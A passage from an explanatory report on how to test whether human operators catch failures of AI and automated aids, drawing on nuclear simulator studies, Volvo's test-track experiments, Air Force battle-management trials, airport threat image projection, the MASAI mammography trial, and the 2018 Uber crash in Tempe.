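They also object to the measure of awareness, a questionnaire in which operators rated how important various plant readings were. A person can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With a freeze probe, operators would have had to report the position itself. Operators also gave their ratings at the end of the scenario, when they may have already worked out what had gone wrong. The experiment therefore does not seem to have established that awareness of the plant's current state rose.

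Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. Suppose each crew responds to the valve with both a manual and a highly automated version, and the difference between its two response times has a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews. With eight crews, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is about 50 seconds. A study that measured an average difference of zero could therefore have missed a delay of up to about 50 seconds, which could be serious in some emergencies. Wickens and colleagues say that researchers who claim no effect should report how large an effect they could have detected.

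They also object that half the trade-off went untested because routine performance was not measured, and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to operators' own reports of being out of the loop. The second objection is less persuasive because people judge their own awareness poorly, although the operators were at least asked about the problem in dispute.

The design had two further weaknesses. All four scenarios involved a stuck valve, which could surprise a crew only once, so most of the runs could not show a first-failure effect. The crews also had little to do besides the procedure, so the experiment may have lacked the competing tasks that made people miss failures in the 1993 complacency experiment.

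### What counts as an automation failure

Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others, without good reasons for the limits they chose. They use three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out.

In a typical laboratory experiment, an aid works until it suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer. Real failures are often harder to locate. As a Turkish Airlines jet approached Amsterdam in 2009, one of its altimeters wrongly indicated that the plane was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it was designed to do just before landing. In other accidents, an autopilot compensated for a problem until it no longer could, which hid the problem from the crew.

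These cases are failures by any definition that includes wrong actions the operator ought to catch, but the stuck valve would count only if the procedure software reported it as closed or carried on as if it were. Skraaning and Jamieson are right that a test should include more than a sudden breakdown of the aid, but a broken valve is still not a good substitute for a faulty aid. Some critics who reject their 2020 conclusion accept the valve as a realistic example of the trouble crews face when using automation.

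Some people who work in laboratories share their complaint about them. Experimenters often make an aid fail at random moments in a fixed share of trials, so volunteers can learn only how often it fails. An experienced pilot or operator may know that an aid is unreliable in heavy rain or just after a restart, and watch it more closely then. This could make experts better than students at catching familiar failures but not new ones.

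*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how displays show the crew what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed but still leads to danger. A tester following this advice would record what the AI's display showed at the moment of failure, as well as what went wrong inside the system. Another reply, *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), says that a list of failure types probably won't directly help prevent failures but could help testers find hazards. A test team could check whether its scenarios include an example of each type on such a list.

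The dispute leaves open whether the laboratory trade-off holds for expert crews. Jamieson and Skraaning's results are a good reason not to assume that every increase in automation makes a professional crew worse at handling trouble. They don't show that a crew will notice when its aid is wrong, which is what a buyer of an AI system most needs to know. The air traffic experiment tested a faulty aid with professionals, and its result somewhat supports the trade-off, but it comes from 20 people and one conflict.

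A better experiment would make the software itself fail without an alarm, for example by marking a step as complete when it wasn't. It would also measure routine work, give crews competing tasks, ask them about the plant's state before they discover the failure, and report results for the first failure separately. It would need far more than eight crews.

### Testing aids for Army pilots

*Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022) applies similar ideas to the US Army's next generation of helicopters. The Army expects pilots to fly while using data from distant sensors and directing small unmanned aircraft launched in flight. The report recommends ways to test aids for this work but doesn't test any.

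It recommends realistic scenarios, including cognitively difficult ones and edge cases. Testers should start with the question they want to answer, then design the study, write the scenarios and choose the measures, considering the known limits of both the technology and the pilot at each step. One of its worked examples is a hypothetical aid that helps a pilot land to pick up ground troops. If such an aid judged landing sites from camera images and worked poorly in dust, testers could have dust hide a ditch just as a radio call diverts the pilot's attention. This scenario would combine a weakness of the software with a weakness of the pilot, and testing them separately might reveal no problem.

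Roth and colleagues describe five kinds of mental work that an aid might help or harm: making sense of the situation, directing attention, managing workload, planning, and communicating with others. They recommend using several measures in a test, because a benefit in one area can hide harm in another. For example, the landing aid might help the pilot choose a site faster but draw the pilot's eyes away from power lines beside the site. Results, observations of how the pilot worked, the pilot's own assessment, and physiological signals could each reveal part of the aid's effect.

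Their definition of decision making also affects what testers should look for. Experts often recognize a situation as similar to an earlier one, check whether the same solution would work, and act without comparing several options. A tester who marked down a pilot for failing to consider three landing sites could be penalizing good judgment. The tester would learn more by checking whether the pilot noticed that the site differed from familiar ones.

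The report also calls for better ways to test several aids together. A route planner and a threat display may each work well alone but give conflicting advice in the same cockpit. A pilot who has trained on each one separately might not know which to believe.

The air traffic and nuclear experiments above did not use modern machine-learning aids. Conventional software usually fails the same way under the same conditions, so a crew has some chance of learning its weaknesses. A machine-learning aid may respond differently to two situations that look alike to the crew, and its supplier may change it with the next update. These differences could make its failures harder to catch, but the older experiments don't show by how much. Chen and colleagues ran simulator trials at different levels of automation for their 2026 study of nuclear operators, but they used the data to calibrate and check a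 model of awareness rather than to find out whether operators would catch a faulty AI aid.

### Few crews and few surprises

Licensed crews are scarce, and testing takes them away from work or training. The NRC has tried to address this with a test facility where novices carry out common control room tasks under more controlled conditions. The NRC later added formerly licensed operators and other nuclear experts. Tests with novices can show which of two displays is easier to read, but not whether a crew with 15 years of experience would question an AI system's diagnosis.

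Even a perfect result is hard to interpret when only a few crews are tested. If all eight crews in a test caught a planted failure, the true detection rate could still be as low as 69% (with 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that at least 90% of crews would catch it, testers would need 29 crews without a miss, which means 87 operators if each crew has three. Running more scenarios with the same eight crews would not produce more first failures, because each crew can have only one.

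With so few crews, random assignment can also give one version of a system all the best crews. The NRC therefore advises against assigning scenarios at random, and asks applicants to give each crew a similar range of scenarios and to vary their order. In a test with eight crews, four scenarios and four versions of an AI system, each crew could face every scenario once and use every version once. Each combination of scenario and version would then be tested only twice, so one unusually good crew could still make a version look better than it is.

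A crew in a simulator also expects trouble, because operators and pilots go there largely to practice emergencies. A control room operator might work 1,800 hours a year without encountering a serious AI failure, but in a simulator test she knows that something will probably go wrong within the hour. She is likely to watch more closely than she does at work, so the test may overestimate how many failures she would catch on the job.

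Testers can reduce this problem by including uneventful scenarios, or by hiding the AI failure behind a more obvious emergency. In the tube leak scenario, the crew expects a fault in the plant and soon notices the falling pressure, but has no particular reason to suspect the AI's ranking. Testers could also plant a failure in a regular training session, where it would attract less attention than in a special test and wouldn't require an extra day in the simulator.

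The consequences of a wrong decision are harder to imitate. The NRC notes that a simulator may lack the conflict between productivity and safety that exists in a real plant. A crew that shuts down a simulated reactor doesn't lose any electricity or have to explain the shutdown to management, as it would in a real plant. Operators may therefore be more willing in a simulator than at work to overrule an AI system that advises them to keep the reactor running. A tester could create some of this pressure by playing a manager who phones to ask why output has fallen.

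## Field trials and military exercises

In a field trial, people use real equipment in a controlled real-world setting, such as a closed test track, reserved airspace or a command post where staff fight a fictional war. Operators in a simulator, by contrast, know that nothing they do can hurt anyone. Field trial participants may be trained professionals or, for consumer products, ordinary users.

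Using real equipment also limits which failures testers can stage. They can let an automated car drive into a soft obstacle, but they can't let it swerve toward an oncoming truck. A safety driver with a second set of controls makes more failures possible. However, if the safety driver brakes one second before a collision, testers can't know whether the participant would have braked half a second later. The participant's response time is then censored, like that of the drone operator whose simulator crashed. Field trials therefore work best for failures that can safely run to the end, which seldom include the most serious ones.

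### Volvo's test-track experiments

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a closed track. All six researchers worked for Volvo Cars. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. Then the car in front changed lanes, revealing an object in the road that the automated car did nothing to avoid.

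The crash figures come from 76 of these drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the setup and analyzes the videos. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 near Gothenburg and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The automation again used the Wizard of Oz technique, with a safety driver in the back seat. A test leader, also in the back, watched the participant's eyes on video and triggered a warning after long or repeated glances away from the road.

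The researchers had told participants to supervise the car continuously and to step in when necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane. Sixty had classroom training on this, and 16 had written instructions. Pipkorn and colleagues call the event a system limitation, not a silent failure, because the car behaved as the researchers had said it might. The difference hardly matters for the drivers, who had to notice the problem without a warning.

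Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The other 46 were free to let go. The object was either an inflatable car or a garbage bag.

| Drivers who crashed | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |

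Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, all while looking at the object. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Each driver met the object only once, so the results show only how drivers responded to a first failure.

Keeping hands on the wheel didn't prevent crashes, but the experiment can't rule out an effect on how often they happen. The 95% range for that effect runs from about 17 percentage points fewer crashes to 25 points more. The 16 drivers who had only written instructions were also all in the group that encountered the garbage bag without having to hold the wheel.

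About the same share of drivers hit the car (8 of 30) as hit the garbage bag (13 of 46), so a reasonable decision to run over the bag instead of swerving probably doesn't explain the result.

### Looking without acting

The videos show that most drivers noticed something odd long before they acted. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the automation to handle the object.

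| Seconds before reaching the object | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The object comes into view over a crest, 206 meters ahead |
| 8 | The car in front hides it again |
| About 7.5 | Typical first sign of surprise, for both high-trust and low-trust drivers |
| 3.5 | The car in front starts to change lanes |
| 2.5 | The object is fully visible |
| 1.9 | Typical low-trust driver starts to steer |
| 1.1 | Typical high-trust driver starts to steer |

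None of the drivers who crashed braked. About a third never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. About 95% said afterward that they had expected the automation to act. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it. A tester who recorded only where drivers looked would have concluded that they were supervising well.

Drivers' gaze earlier in the drive was more informative. About 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding 30 minutes. The reminders brought drivers' eyes back to the road, but drivers can look at the road without working out what they may have to do next.

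Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. This doesn't establish that trust causes crashes, because drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit a car without steering is likely to conclude that she trusted the automation. The difference in steering times doesn't establish it either, because the high-trust group includes everyone who crashed. Among drivers who avoided the object, those with high and low trust steered at similar times. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association only.

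None of the 76 participants drove the same stretch manually, so these figures don't show how many crashes the automation caused. An attentive driver in an ordinary car might sometimes hit an object that appears three seconds ahead. The track also had no other traffic, and they knew researchers were watching.

### What other driving studies found

Several studies, most of them in simulators, have tested failures that would be too dangerous on a track, and some have included the missing comparison with less automated driving. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with automation that steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. With the automation, drivers began to respond to hazards later and had less time left before a collision. Pipkorn and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and coauthors in which adaptive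 cruise control, which normally keeps its distance from the car ahead, failed to brake and gave no warning. Its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to expect the car to brake for them.

Holding the wheel may help drivers more when the automation fails to steer correctly than when it fails to avoid a stationary car. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the automation reached its limit in a bend, and all 32 participants drifted into the oncoming lane. Drivers first had to get their hands back to the wheel, which lengthened their steering reaction times to between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the car drifted out of its lane without an alert. Drivers responded better if the car had made them hold the wheel after they ignored warnings to look ahead.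 A driver already holding the wheel can correct a drift by reflex, but to avoid a stationary car, she must first decide that the automation will not do so.

The 32 participants also experienced phantom braking, where the car brakes for no reason. Twenty-five failed to override it with the accelerator, although half the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. Knowing that a failure can happen, and even how to correct it, seems to help drivers little if they have never practiced the correction.

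*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) found that response times to steering failures depend on how severe the failure is and how mentally busy the driver is. The paper's model includes these factors, along with variation between and within drivers, and predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A tester who stages one failure with a driver who isn't mentally busy therefore can't apply the average response time to other failures or to a driver who is deep in conversation.

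### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military exercises can involve whole teams and much more complicated decisions. In 2025, the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams build AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and decide how to respond to targets and emergencies. The battle is simulated, but the battle managers are professionals. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH linked tools for the three tasks that the earlier events had tested separately.

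| Event | Task | Comparison | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Battle managers without tools, then with them | Decisions seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | Match a weapon to a target | People alone against people with tools | 30 times as many options, with accuracy similar to people's |
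| DASH 3 | Plan a complete course of action | People's plans against the tools' plans | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH | All three tasks in sequence | Work before and after getting the tools | One captain's estimate of five or six taskings in the time of one |

The first event comes closest to a test of the team. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* that battle managers first worked through a scenario unaided, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with the new tools. The tools' errors were "on par with human error", but Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office, doesn't report how many the battle managers corrected.

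In the second event, two of the software teams each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, as Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. At ten seconds each, a battle manager would need almost 17 hours to review 6,000 solutions. In practice she would look only at the first few, so a tester needs to know how often those are wrong and whether she can recognize the errors.

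Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the event, was more cautious than the official release. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software took about eight seconds, compared with 16 minutes for people, but that not all of its plans were viable. He said the tools could overlook problems such as cloud over the target of an infrared-guided weapon. For the foreseeable future, he said, someone would have to check the plans.

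### What the DASH 3 figures compare

According to the official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, people at the third event, in September 2025, took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools were up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

These figures compare machines with people, but they don't show how well people did with the tools, which is the arrangement the Air Force says it wants. Some participants evidently did work with the machine plans. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen described some of the plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The published figures leave out the time needed to improve such a plan. If a battle manager needed ten minutes to check and correct a plan that the tool made in one minute, she would take 11 minutes instead of 19, a saving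 of 42%.

The comparison also favors the machines because it sets the best results from seven software teams against the figure for people in general. If all seven tools were equally good, each producing viable plans 85% of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, chance alone would raise the best score to about 93% on average. The fastest tool may also not have been the most accurate.

The event's design also explains people's low score. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the event, told Breaking Defense that the organizers had deliberately taken participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space or electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience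 of electronic warfare. In the first two events, which involved narrower tasks, the tools were only about as accurate as people. A fairer comparison for the third would be with a staff that included naval, space and electronic warfare specialists.

People who can make a viable plan only about half the time may also struggle to recognize a bad one, as the experiments pooled by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who works on the DASH series, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The DASH 3 figures don't test this prediction, though it may turn out to be true.

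### Nobody has reported how many wrong plans people caught

The published accounts of DASH and MASH do not report measurements of situation awareness, detection rates for wrong machine plans or false-alarm rates. The Air Force may have some of this evidence, because its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the release gives no figures. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions workload data from a later event, in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The only finding it reports from these data is that the two services face similar decision-making problems.

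Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations during DASH 3, but the number of outputs the organizers checked is unpublished. If they had checked 100 and found none, the true rate could still be about 3%. Even the best tool also produced some plans that weren't viable, and an operator has to catch those whether or not they count as hallucinations.

Testers could measure this with an existing kind of exercise. In DASH 3, staff introduced bad weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Testers could plant a version of Claude's infrared error the same way. Suppose 40 battle managers each receive a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon. For 20 of them, a routine weather message that the tool doesn't receive reports thick cloud over the target. For the other 20, the message reports clear sky. If 12 of the first group reject the plan because of the cloud and three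 of the second group also reject it, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 15%. Because the battle is simulated, testers could also stop it for freeze probes in separate runs.

MASH makes such a test more urgent because its tools pass their results to one another. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A battle manager who sees a well-constructed plan may have no reason to question the first tool's result about the target.

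The common display could make AI failures harder to detect. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley presents the display as an advantage because it looked the same whichever company's software was running. That makes the tools easier to learn, but a battle manager who has discovered that one company's tool handles weather badly needs to know when she is using it.

### Practice, preparation and sponsorship

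In DASH 1, battle managers always worked without the tools first, so they had already practiced when they started using them. Practice alone would be unlikely to make people seven times as fast, but it could produce a smaller gain in decision quality. Testers could separate the effect of practice from that of the tools by having half the crews start with the tools.

The same problem affects MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool. But the team had also gained experience with the scenario during that week. A group that continued without the tools would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

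The tools also changed during MASH, because developers sat behind the operators and revised the software in response to their comments. The plans improved in the second week. This is a good way to develop a tool, but it makes for a poor evaluation because the developers fit the software to these particular people and problems. The operators also had orders to look for the AI's limitations, so they would probably catch more errors than a crew in combat with other things to do. Even a good detection rate from such an event would need checking with new crews and an unfamiliar scenario.

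Preparation was unequal in DASH 3, although people and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The people had to read and remember the briefing, and Breaking Defense reports that they often forgot parts of it under pressure. Giving them a well-organized reference table might have narrowed the gap. It is fair to count the company's preparation as part of the product if the company can do the same before a real operation, but a test should then include a late change to the data that nobody has time to clean up.

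The Air Force also organized the experiments, chose which results to announce and wrote most of the published accounts. It released the DASH 3 percentages without the number of plans, the differences between crews or the method for judging viability, so readers can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. Sponsorship doesn't have to ruin a study. Volvo's own researchers reported that more than a quarter of drivers crashed while supervising an automated Volvo, and they published their methods in a scientific journal, where outsiders can look for weaknesses.

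Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

### Pilots who supervise an AI in flight

Aircraft would provide a severe test of supervision, but published measurements of how well pilots monitor an AI pilot in real flight are hard to find. According to The War Zone, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched his off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

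The incident could be a hit or a false alarm, depending on what the assistant would have done next. To find out, testers could let the software keep computing its commands without sending them to the controls, then compare those commands with what a safe pilot would have done.

A test might have an AI pilot hold 20,000 feet while the human pilot handles radio calls. At some point, the aircraft would start to descend at 100 feet a minute without an alarm. A second pilot would take over at 18,000 feet, which gives the first pilot 20 minutes to notice. Flights without a descent would show how often pilots intervene unnecessarily. The test would be too dangerous at 300 feet, where the aircraft would hit the ground in three minutes. Testers could report the share of pilots who noticed within three minutes at high altitude, although a pilot near the ground would probably watch the altimeter more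 closely.

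## Evidence from systems in use

People in a trial know they are being tested, and even the Air Force events lasted only two weeks. Daily use provides evidence over months or years, from people with real responsibilities and other work to do. But nobody controls when the AI fails, and failures often go unnoticed. Employers and researchers address these problems by inserting test items into ordinary work, comparing results across thousands of cases, or reconstructing a single failure.

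### Fictitious threats in real luggage

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each bag can pass. Bombs and guns almost never turn up, so an airport could employ a screener for years without learning that she would miss them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP). The software merges a stored X-ray image of a threat, such as a bomb, into the image of a passenger's bag, matching its color and brightness to the objects around it. The screener inspects the bag like any other and gets feedback on whether she caught the threat. If she misses it, nothing dangerous gets on the plane, because the threat is only an image.

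TIP measures each screener's hit rate, the share of fictitious threats they detect. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport.

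An individual screener's detection rate is much less certain than an airport's average. A screener who catches 88% of these threats in the long run and sees 50 of them in a month has about a 3% chance of catching fewer than 40. If the minimum were 80%, an airport with 300 equally good screeners would send about ten of them for retraining each month because of chance alone.

The hit rate also leaves out false alarms, so a screener could raise her hit rate by sending more bags for a manual search. But airports can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly easily, because real threats are so rare that nearly every search of a bag without a fictitious threat is a false alarm, at least for bombs and guns.

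Some of the fictitious threats also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 images from their own airport's machines, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle to neatly packed belongings. In others, it was somewhere a terrorist would not put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

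Riz à Porta and colleagues think that hit rates on threat image projection (TIP) probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because screeners can spot some projected threats by their unrealistic placement, such as a gun floating above a purse. They still consider the rates suitable for comparing screeners, since those who do well on TIP also tend to do well on a certification test.

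TIP also changes the performance it measures by making threats more common, partly to counteract the prevalence problem. Its hit rate therefore describes screeners who regularly see threats rather than those who never do.

### Planting wrong AI output in live work

TIP tests whether people find threats rather than whether they correct a machine, but a hospital could adapt it to test a pharmacist who checks AI-written discharge summaries. Software would occasionally show her a summary with a wrong dose. After she accepted or flagged it, the software would reveal that it was a test and replace the summary with the correct version before anyone acted on it.

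This would be safe only if the hospital kept the planted dose out of the patient's record, out of other people's view and out of any data used to retrain the model. If the testing software crashed, the summary would have to stay locked until someone restored the right dose. It would also make sense to leave out urgent cases and to have someone outside the pharmacy who knows about every planted error and can stop the test. Like airport screeners, the pharmacists could know about the tests without knowing when they will happen.

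The floating guns show that planted errors should look like the model's own. A tester who invents a wrong dose may choose one that is off by a factor of ten, while the model tends to copy last year's dose. Errors that staff have already caught in the model's output are a better source, although they exclude the kinds nobody has noticed yet.

With 20,000 summaries a year, planting an error in one of every 500 would give 40 observations. If the pharmacists caught 24, their detection rate would be 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the department is a serious safeguard, but ten pharmacists would have only four planted errors each, too few to rank them. Planting more would make the individual rates more precise, but it would also make errors more common than they really are and take up more of the pharmacists' time.

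The method doesn't work as well at the bedside. A nurse would notice that a fictitious patient wasn't on the ward, and a falsely low risk score for a real patient could lead to that patient's death. A remote-monitoring center could add a fictitious patient to its screens, using vital signs recorded from someone else. It's hard to think of a safe equivalent for a car on a public road.

### Breast cancers found and missed in Sweden

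Hospitals that can't plant errors can still compare patients' outcomes with and without AI. Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. This reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

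The researchers published the number of cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and the number of interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a woman's negative screening result and before her next screening is due.

| | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
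| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with only a slightly higher rate of false positives. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the plausible range runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The trial was designed to check that AI didn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The result met that standard, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

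The share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The AI group's extra cancers probably include some that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding these earlier is the purpose of screening. They may also include some that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the share found at screening without helping anyone.

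MASAI gives a buyer much stronger evidence about whether the whole procedure is safe than an experiment with 50 recorded mammograms does, because the radiologists had real patients and cancer was as rare as it normally is. Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but MASAI suggests that a procedure can still do well overall when wrong suggestions are uncommon.

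The trial says much less about how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. A cancer can reach the published totals in several ways.

| What the software did | What the radiologist did | Where the cancer is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a high score | Called the woman back | Found at screening |
| Gave a low score | Saw the cancer anyway | Found at screening |
| Gave a high score | Dismissed it | Interval cancer, or found at a later screening |
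| Gave a low score | Missed it too | Interval cancer, or found at a later screening |
| Had nothing to find, because the cancer wasn't yet visible | Had nothing to find | Interval cancer, or found at a later screening |

Only the fourth row contains AI misses that the radiologist also missed. Suppose that 40 of the 82 interval cancers weren't visible at screening, that the software gave 15 a high score that a radiologist dismissed, and that both missed the other 27. Suppose also that radiologists found nine cancers despite a low score. Leaving aside cancers that surface only at a later screening, they would have caught 9 of the software's 36 misses, or 25%. If they had instead found 81 cancers this way, they would have caught 75% of the software's misses, with the same number of interval cancers.

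To calculate the real figure, researchers would need the software's score for every cancer, and experts would have to review the old mammograms to decide which cancers had been visible. The experts shouldn't know which women later became ill, because a faint shadow is easier to see if you know a tumor grew there.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

A doctor can catch what an AI system misses only if she can still find things without it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues investigated whether doctors at four colonoscopy centers in Poland had lost some of this ability. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the live video. After that, whether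 doctors used it depended on the date of the examination.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
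| After, without AI | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. (This is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, not the share of adenomas they found, since nobody knows how many they missed.)

The study's design can't establish that AI makes doctors lose their skills, although many news reports treated the drop as proof of it. No comparable centers went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed could explain the drop. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex. The doctors were also busier, as the number of examinations in the study rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382, and a doctor with less time may withdraw the camera faster and see less.

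The last row of the table gives this objection some support. Earlier randomized trials generally found that such software helps doctors find more adenomas, yet the detection rate with AI was lower than the unaided rate had been a few months earlier. Either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something had made adenomas less common or harder to find, with or without AI.

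Three months is also a short time for a doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. A change of habit seems at least as likely. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively on days when it doesn't, and she could perhaps correct this habit much faster than she could regain a lost skill.

A better study would introduce the software at different centers at different times, in random order. If unaided detection fell by six points at centers with AI and by four at centers that didn't have it yet, only two points of the drop would be due to AI.

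### What logs of overrides and approvals record

Most organizations will never run a trial, but their software records when people accept or reject its output. The easiest figure to get from these logs is the override rate, the share of outputs that people reject or change. The rate can be the same when the system is very good as when the people checking its output are very poor at catching errors, as in these two invented wards.

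| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that nurses overrode | 9 | 9 |
| Right outputs that nurses overrode | 1 | 1 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 9% |

The hospital could tell the wards apart by having experts check 200 outputs that the nurses accepted. The experts would expect to find about 18 errors from ward B and probably none from ward A.

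Even a rough estimate of the AI's error rate makes the log more informative, because people can't have caught more errors than they overrode:

detection rate ≤ override rate / AI's error rate

*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli magazine *+972* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people in Gaza as targets. The system reportedly made errors as much as 10% of the time. If reviewers approved 99% of the outputs of a system with a 10% error rate, they would catch only a tenth of its errors even if every rejection were correct.

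A high override rate is just as ambiguous, since people may be rejecting bad advice or ignoring good advice. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode about 53% of some 157,000 drug alerts. The researchers examined a sample of the overrides and judged only about half of them appropriate. The alerts came from conventional software, but the same kind of review would work for an AI system.

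Approval times are only a partial check on how carefully people review an AI's output. A pharmacist who approves a five-page summary in two seconds hasn't read it, but a four-minute approval doesn't prove careful reading, because the pharmacist may have been on the phone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. If they are right, human review could be a poor safeguard even when the logged approvals are slow and conscientious.

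### The 2018 crash in Tempe

An investigation examines one case in far more detail than logs, which record what people did thousands of times but seldom why. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator.

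| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors first detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software changes its classification repeatedly, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is coming and, by design, holds back from braking for one second |
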